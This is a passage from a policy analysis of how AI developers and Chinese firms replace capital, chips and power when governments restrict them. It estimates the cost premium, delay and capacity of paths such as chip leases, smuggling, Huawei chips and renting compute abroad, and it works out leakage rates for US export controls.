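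In Europe, MGX has helped to pay for computing itself. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral plan to build up to 3 GW of data centres in France, with priority access for Mistral. Based on Epoch AI's figures for American costs, 3 GW would cost about $114 billion, so the partners will probably need many other investors to build it all. But the arrangement could give Mistral far more computing than it could pay for by selling its own shares.

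### Money from suppliers

A developer can also raise capital from its suppliers. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and invested about $8 billion in it in instalments between 2023 and 2025, beginning with convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Fortune (2026) reports that by April 2026 Amazon held $42.2 billion of these notes and $32 billion of non-voting preferred stock, valued at the price investors had paid in February. A rule that counted only voting shares would not have covered any of this investment.

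Amazon can also lend to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing to Anthropic, so the loan grows with the bill it helps to pay. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more.

When Anthropic listed on the stock market, it sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public and $26.0 billion privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these companies make chips or memory for AI, so some of the money may well return to them as orders.

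A hypothetical example shows why such deals are hard to restrict. A chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker has spent a net $4 billion and holds shares worth $10 billion. If a government banned the share purchase, the chip maker could sell the chips at a large discount, or deliver them now and accept payment in five years. Either way, the developer would get the same chips without raising capital that an equity rule could count.

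### A $35 billion lease

A June 2026 deal shows how far a developer can increase spending without selling shares. Anthropic wanted Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps to make. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for this one deal, to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the terms.

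| Source of money | Amount | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Senior debt, first part | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds |
| Senior debt, second part | $24.0 billion | 5.75% |
| Junior debt, without Broadcom's backing | $4.5 billion | 8.5% |
| Equity from Atlas SP, part of Apollo | $0.8 billion | None; Atlas owns the company |

The separate company repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and if the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom covers all remaining losses on the senior debt. Senior lenders therefore rely mainly on Broadcom's finances, so they accept much lower interest than the junior lenders.

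李 reports in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* that the deal pays for more than a gigawatt of computing. That is about the size of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Equity makes up only 2.3% of the money, and none of it went into Anthropic. A rule that stopped Anthropic from selling shares would not have affected the deal. Neither would a limit on Anthropic's own borrowing, because the separate company is the borrower.

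A government could catch this kind of spending by counting lease payments as well as purchases. Officials could start with listed companies, which already report their lease obligations in their accounts, but private companies publish much less. Officials would also have to decide how to treat a data centre that someone else builds and rents to several developers, since no single developer is responsible for the whole cost.

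Such leases are becoming common. 董 compares the Broadcom guarantee to one that Meta gave for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta's guarantee let the project's bonds trade much like Meta's own. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that three banks and Blackstone agreed in October to provide $63 billion for a second, larger chip deal for Anthropic. The two deals total $98 billion.

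### Cost and speed

If the first part of the senior debt costs about 5%, first-year interest on the June deal is about $2.1 billion, or 6% of the debt. Without Broadcom's guarantee, lenders might have charged 8.5% on all of the debt, which would add about $0.9 billion to that year's interest. The chips cost about $7 billion a year when spread over five years, so losing the guarantee would raise the yearly cost of chips and interest by about 10% at first, and by less as the separate company repaid the debt. This cost premium of 1.1 times is low compared with those for smuggled chips or Huawei's chips.

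The true premium could be higher, because without Broadcom's promise, lenders might refuse to lend $35 billion at any reasonable rate. Debt is also riskier than equity for a developer whose revenue disappoints, because shareholders absorb losses but lease payments are still due. A developer that has financed most of its chips this way could then fail quickly.

Equity can be much more expensive than debt if the developer succeeds. Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic had grown to about $74 billion on paper by April 2026. That gain would otherwise have belonged to Anthropic's other shareholders. A limit on equity might have left them better off if the company could have borrowed the money in 2023, but that seems doubtful for a start-up with little revenue.

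Money moves faster than hardware. Wallstreetcn reported on 9 May that the chip lease was under discussion and on 6 June that it was complete, although the talks had presumably started earlier. A listing takes longer. Anthropic confidentially filed its draft papers at the start of June, and its shares began trading about five and a half months later, on 19 November. It had completed its $30 billion and $65 billion private rounds within about three months of each other.

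DeepSeek's second round was slower, though it still took only months. It was meant to close by the end of August, but investors hesitated over the valuation and it was still open in early October. Building a data centre usually takes a year or more, so a developer that loses an investor can often find another before the project is ready for its chips. An established developer also has time to plan, unlike a start-up that needs cash to pay its staff next month.

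State investors may want more than a financial return, though the terms are mostly secret. Gulf governments want AI industries of their own, including the large campuses planned in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia. In China, Liang put 20 billion yuan into the first round, which suggests he thought control was worth paying for. A less wealthy founder would have less choice about whose money to accept.

### Whether there is enough money

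The largest developers' spending commitments are large even for sovereign funds. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. MGX's entire $49 billion fund would cover about 5% of that. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 1.3 GW, and MGX has already invested part of the money in 14 companies.

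Anthropic's other sources are much larger.

| Source in 2026 | Amount | Share of $895 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Private rounds in February and May | $95 billion | 11% |
| Public listing, Anthropic's own proceeds | $91.6 billion | 10% |
| Private share sale to chip and cloud companies | $26.0 billion | 3% |
| Two chip-financing deals | $98 billion | 11% |
| Total | About $311 billion | 35% |

The comparison is generous, because Anthropic also needs money for salaries and existing costs, and the chip deals may pay for computing outside the $895 billion. But the commitments fall due over several years, and customers will pay for part of them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the same filing. At that rate, the remaining $584 billion equals more than eight years of revenue, but quarterly revenue had grown from only $1.4 billion a year earlier.

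In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, Hutcheson (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Demand for Anthropic's shares seems to support this. Investors ordered close to seven times as many shares as the company offered, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gulf News, although investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the listing beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June.

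Investors are still willing to buy, but there are some signs that they are resisting the price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had reduced its own target to $1.25 trillion.

### Is capital the easiest input to replace?

There is a good case that capital is easier to replace than chips or power. A dollar from Abu Dhabi buys the same chip as a dollar from California, whereas a Huawei chip is slower than an Nvidia one and needs different software. Moving money across borders doesn't require a factory, a pipeline or a building permit. Money also takes many forms, so a rule written for shares won't cover loans, leases or discounts. In the earlier formula, the elasticity of substitution between capital from different sources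 is very high.

Foreign and state money can help a developer get around rules about who may invest, but not a limit on its total spending, because money from every source would count towards that limit. Under such a limit, the developer could only get more from each dollar, with cheaper sites or better training methods, or use donated computing.

Sceptics reply that very few investors can invest this much. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI took more than half of it. The same investors appear in round after round. MGX has backed Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so a ban on Gulf money would affect all three at once, and they would then compete for the remaining investors. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that even Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors for the first time to fill MGX's fund.

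Guarantees could also run short. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW of computing by 2028. If each gigawatt cost $35 billion and Broadcom backed the same share as in June, it would guarantee about $600 billion of debt. Lenders might doubt that Broadcom could pay if several developers failed together, which is when the lenders would most need the guarantee. Lenders can also pull back when a government changes the rules, as they did with loans to a data-centre operator in Malaysia.

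For these reasons, a few famous developers can probably replace restricted capital easily in a boom, but doing so is probably much harder for a smaller company or in a bad year for the markets. All the evidence on Gulf funds, chip leases and record listings comes from a period when investors were eager to own AI companies.

American investors also bring what the Treasury's proposal calls "intangible benefits", such as contacts and help with management. A state fund may provide the money but not these benefits. Wiseman and Tang quote Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who thinks capital can speed up the development of military technology as surely as a technology transfer can.

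DeepSeek is a poor example for this argument, because it built V3 without outside investors. Its backers also now include Tencent, which knows the Chinese internet business better than an American fund would. The argument is more convincing for young companies that want to sell abroad and need introductions to customers and staff there. Manus, which took Benchmark's money and later moved to Singapore, may be one, though moving abroad can also help a company get chips and access to American AI models.

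## Which paths are cheapest, fastest and largest

A leading developer can replace a lost investor within months, at perhaps 10% extra cost. Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's costs more than twice as much, and Huawei can't make enough of them. The table compares all the paths. M marks a figure from recorded dates or amounts, E an estimate that depends on assumptions or disputed reports, and U an unknown.

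| Path | Cost premium | Lag | Capacity | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Around chip rules** | | | | |
| Nvidia and AMD chips cut down to fit the rule | 2 to 2.5 for H20s used in training (E) | 1 to 6 months (M) | About 400,000 H100e from late 2022 to 2025 (E) | New thresholds, Beijing's import limits |
| Huawei's chips | 2.2, or 3.5 with poor software (E) | Over a year (E) | 880,000 H100e in 2026 (E) | Memory, then chip factories |
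| Smuggling | 1.3 to 1.7 (E) | Over a year at first, later weeks (E) | 480,000 H100e in 2025 (E) | Inspections, small orders, lack of repairs |
| Renting abroad | About 1 (E) | Almost none for chips already running (M) | 670,000 to 1 million H100e in use (E) | US licences since November 2026 |
| Longer runs | About 1 (E) | The extra training time | No added computing | Ageing methods after about 7 months |
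| Better methods | U | 15 months to make up a tenfold shortage (E) | U | Research also needs chips |
| **Around power rules** | | | | |
| Moving data centres | Below 1 in Johor (E) | 1 to 4 years (E) | 879 MW in Johor in two years (M) | Grid connections, limits elsewhere |
| Gas power on site | 1.07 to 1.14 (E) | About 9 months for 495 MW (E) | About 1 GW per site (E) | Air permits, gas supply |
| Splitting a run | About 1.05 (E) | U | U | A limit on a company's total power |
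| More efficient chips | About 2 for early replacement (E) | U | 1.5 times the computing per megawatt (E) | The pace of new chip designs |
| **Around capital rules** | | | | |
| Foreign, state and supplier money | About 1.1 (E) | 1 to 6 months (M) | About $311 billion for one developer in 2026 (M) | A limit on total spending, wary investors |

Nobody has properly measured any of the cost premiums, because most of the prices are private. Premiums can only be usefully compared between paths around the same kind of rule, since a Chinese developer that lacks chips gains nothing from a cheap gas turbine.

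### China's computing, counted by source

Only the chip rules have been in force long enough for anyone to add up how much compute came through each path. In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
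| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The legal import figure is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of it comes from about 1.5 million H20s. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing, and Alibaba, Cambricon and others make up the rest. The smuggling figure is much less stable. Zakaria's central estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Zakaria considers the remote access figure the most uncertain, and none of the four big American cloud companies would say how much of its computing serves Chinese firms.

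A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria places inside China. If they were counting 8-bit operations, the total is only 800,000 H100e.

Zakaria's colleague Corvino worked separately from the demand side and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, serving users takes 431,000, and another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and divided the total by 0.2.

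The agreement between the two totals is weak confirmation, because Corvino's method gives 5.6 million if 10% of the chips are in use and 1.9 million if 30% are. The method also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Corvino's training budget equals about 34,000 H100e running all year. Adding that to the 237,000 and dividing by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million.

### From shares to leakage rates

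By Zakaria's figures, smuggling and remote access supplied 1.48 million of China's 2.84 million H100e, or 52%. A leakage rate is instead a share of the compute the rules would have removed. These two paths restored about half of that compute if the total was 3 million H100e, or about a sixth if it was 9 million. The 52% also leaves out substitution, such as H20s and Huawei chips bought in place of H100s.

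To calculate a leakage rate, we therefore have to assume how much China would have bought without controls. Fortune (2024) reports that China once made up as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but that its share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage by early 2024. The estimates in earlier sections assume that China would have kept a 26% share of the world's roughly 22 million H100e, or 5.7 million.

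The share could be lower, because American companies have been outspending everyone else and Beijing itself now limits purchases of Nvidia chips. It could also be higher, since IFP estimated that in its most aggressive export scenario, China would gain 1.1 times as much new computing as the United States in 2026.

The table applies three assumptions to Zakaria's figures. The column for cut-down chips leaves out about 63,000 H100e that China bought before the controls began.

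| China's share without controls | Computing removed | Cut-down chips | Chinese chips | Smuggling | Renting | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.9 million H100e | 14% | 32% | 16% | 36% | 97% |
| 26% | 5.7 million H100e | 7% | 16% | 8% | 18% | 49% |
| 40% | 8.8 million H100e | 5% | 10% | 5% | 12% | 32% |

The first row is near 100% because it assumes that China would have had a 13% share of the world's computing without controls. China's 2.8 million H100e is already about 13% of the total, so this assumption implies that the controls removed nothing overall. The other two rows are more informative and suggest that developers had regained between a third and a half of the lost computing by the end of 2025.

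Even those rates are probably too high, because they count every Chinese chip and every rental as a response to the rules. Without the rules, Huawei would still have sold some AI chips, and ByteDance would still have rented some computing abroad to serve its foreign users. If half of the Chinese chips and half of the rentals were responses, the rates would fall to 64%, 32% and 21%. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e would add 2 to 7 percentage points.

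### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling, forecast that China would acquire computing equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. His forecast excluded rented chips. A B300, like a B200, counts as about 2.25 H100e at 8-bit precision, so the forecast comes to about 720,000 H100e, with a range of 340,000 to 1.35 million.

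| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | What is known by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | About 430,000 | About 89,000 sold, going by Nvidia's revenue |
| Huawei chips made in China | About 180,000 | 880,000, on Epoch AI's estimate, including chips with foreign parts |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries | About 110,000 | Unknown |

The forecast for H200s looked reasonable when Washington approved the sales, but Beijing objected. Brookings reports that Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had no current plans to resume shipments.

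The size of the forecast's error depends partly on whether H200s stored in Hong Kong count as acquired by China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said that about 600,000 were there, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If the 600,000 count, China got more H200s than Grunewald expected. But they would have cost about $16 billion at the reported price of $27,000 each, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not have been paid for most of them yet, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

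Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold back Huawei. The shortage occurred, but Huawei got around much of it by putting slower memory into half of its chips and using up foreign stock. So Grunewald's forecast for the total was probably too low, even though the forecast for H200s was too high. Huawei's chips and the H200s sold add up to about 970,000 H100e. If smuggling continued at its estimated 2025 rate, smuggled chips would bring the total to about 1.45 million, just above the top of Grunewald's range.

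### The order by cost and by speed

For a Chinese developer that wants to train a large model, renting chips abroad is the cheapest way around the chip rules. Smuggling is the next cheapest, followed by Huawei's chips and H20s, which cost about the same as each other for the same amount of computing. H20s would rank much higher for serving users because of their fast memory.

Smuggling has become more expensive. AsiaOne reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. This price is about double what IFP reported for spring 2025. A worldwide shortage of memory may explain part of the increase. If servers cost twice the normal price, a complete data centre would cost about 1.7 times as much as normal, which is still less than one built with Huawei's chips.

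Renting is again the fastest path, followed by Nvidia's redesigned chips. Smuggling and Huawei's chips each took more than a year, though established smugglers can now respond much faster. According to Zakaria, Huawei began producing the 910B and 910C only in early 2024.

The ranking of the paths changes with the size of the project. A start-up that needs 700 H100s can still rent them, because the November 2026 rule requires a licence only above about 760. A developer that wants 10^26 operations in 100 days needs the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s. Renting that many for several years would cost around $1 billion at the price Tencent agreed in Japan. Buying the same computing power, including buildings, would cost $1.9 to $2.5 billion with smuggled chips or $3.2 billion with Huawei's.

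Renting 29,000 H100e now needs an American licence, which leaves the two expensive options, smuggling and buying from Huawei. Smuggling that many would take six deals the size of the largest resale deal on Epoch AI's list. Huawei could supply the same amount from about 3% of its 2026 output, so a company with good connections in Beijing might choose Huawei despite the higher price. No single path is enough for a cluster of 500,000 H100e, which would take well over half of Huawei's annual output, or more than smugglers brought in during 2025.

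An American developer can buy whatever chips it likes, so power is the more likely obstacle. If it has to open a data center within a year, gas turbines are probably its best choice. If it has two to four years, it can move abroad, and Johor's experience suggests this may even save money. During a one-year pause, waiting could be cheaper than turbines or moving. A developer's size matters most when capital is limited, because a famous company can replace lost funding far more easily than a start-up can.

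### How the paths affect one another

Closing one path sends buyers to the next, which then becomes more expensive. Beijing's limits on H200 imports had this effect even though they weren't American rules. AsiaOne links higher prices in the unofficial market to a shortage of authorised chips and reports that buyers have turned to intermediaries and indirect routes.

Large companies have also turned to weaker hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card has a TPP just under 4,800, the order provides about 900,000 H100e at around $38,000 each, compared with $27,000 for a licensed H200. If the cards are slower, the order provides fewer H100e and each one costs more. The companies have only ordered the cards, and Washington could still restrict them,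 as it did the H20.

How much computing a government removes by closing one path depends on how far the others can expand. If Chinese companies lost the million H100e that Zakaria thinks they rent, smugglers would have to bring in about twice their estimated 2025 volume, on top of their existing trade, to replace it. Huawei already can't make as many chips as its customers want. Closing the rental path would therefore probably reduce China's computing much more in the first year than closing a small path would, and prices for the remaining computing would rise sharply.

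The other paths can expand over several years. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese developers starting to adapt their models to Chinese chips and working closely with the chipmakers. A rule that drives customers to Huawei therefore also helps remove one of Huawei's main weaknesses. Beijing is encouraging this. According to AsiaOne, officials planned to approve limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for serving users.

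Several paths also depend on advanced memory, which is their most important shared bottleneck. Huawei's chips, legal H200s, smuggled Blackwells and chips rented abroad all use it, and most of it comes from the same three manufacturers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of rising costs and limited supply. Inside China, Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the memory made by CXMT to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as Alibaba, Baidu and other chip designers compete for it. Part of any increase in those companies' output would then use memory that Huawei would otherwise have received.

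Electricity is another shared bottleneck, though usually not in mainland China. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would draw about 765 MW, based on IFP's figure for server power. The city lacks the power even for the smaller number of licensed chips that must stay there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

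### Do the leaks defeat the rule?

People who think the chip controls have failed usually point to what Chinese developers have built. Brookings notes that DeepSeek's January 2025 model showed that Chinese AI was much more advanced than many people had thought. Kumar (2025), an engineering professor writing in Fortune, argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, so China can succeed without them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that using many weaker chips may be "radically inefficient" but still works. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument when he asked why China couldn't simply use 4 or 10 times as many chips, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports.

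Supporters of the controls point to total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that even under assumptions it considered very aggressive, Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Lennart Heim, a researcher quoted in The Wire China, calls Huawei's reported stockpile of 2 to 3 million chips "tiny" compared with an American supply equivalent to more than 60 million.

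CFR's calculation has held up well. Its aggressive assumption was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which is the number Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. Huawei's share of computing is still below 4% this year. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Kumar and Huang are arguing about the cost premium, while CFR and Heim are arguing about capacity. If Huawei could make as many chips as its customers were willing to pay for, a premium of 2.2 would be only a nuisance for a rich company. But matching Nvidia's output in 2026 would take about 26 times as much computing as Huawei will produce, so Huang's suggestion works for one cluster but not for a whole country.

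At 40% of peak speed, the 2.8 million H100e in Zakaria's total could perform 10^26 operations in about a day, so China has enough computing power for a large training run if a developer can gather a small part of it in one place. But those chips also have to serve hundreds of millions of users and support every other developer's research. Colossus 2 alone now has about half as much computing power as that total.

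The earlier estimate that methods improve sixfold a year gives a rough measure of how long the rules have delayed Chinese developers. At that rate, halving a developer's computing delays any given capability by ln 2 / 1.79 years, or about 4.6 months. If China would have had 26% of the world's computing without controls, the controls have roughly halved its computing, a delay of nearly five months. If its share would have been 40%, the delay is about eight months, and if 13%, close to zero. This assumes that developers would have equally good methods, and spend the same share of their computing on their best model, with or without the rules.

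Capable Chinese models are weak evidence that chips don't matter unless we know which chips trained them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Tan. Those models show that the rules had gaps and that good chips are worth going abroad for. To support Kumar's argument, a developer would have to train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, without relying heavily on a stronger American model's answers, and disclose how many chips it used and for how long.

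Supporters of the controls need to show that having less computing has held Chinese developers back. Delayed models, limits on customer use, or high prices for computing inside China would all be evidence of this. The tripling of H200 prices suggests that the controls have had an effect, although in 2024 Nvidia chips were reportedly cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Supporters also need totals that include rented chips, since Epoch AI's 5% covers only what Chinese companies own, and Zakaria's total, which includes renting and smuggling, is more than twice as high.

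A better test may come in 2027, when existing data centres with large Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain American licences. If most of those customers lose access and Chinese models then fall further behind, rented chips were supplying much of the computing behind those models. If the gap stays the same for a year or more, either the other paths could supply more computing than these estimates suggest or Chinese developers needed less of it than their rivals assumed.
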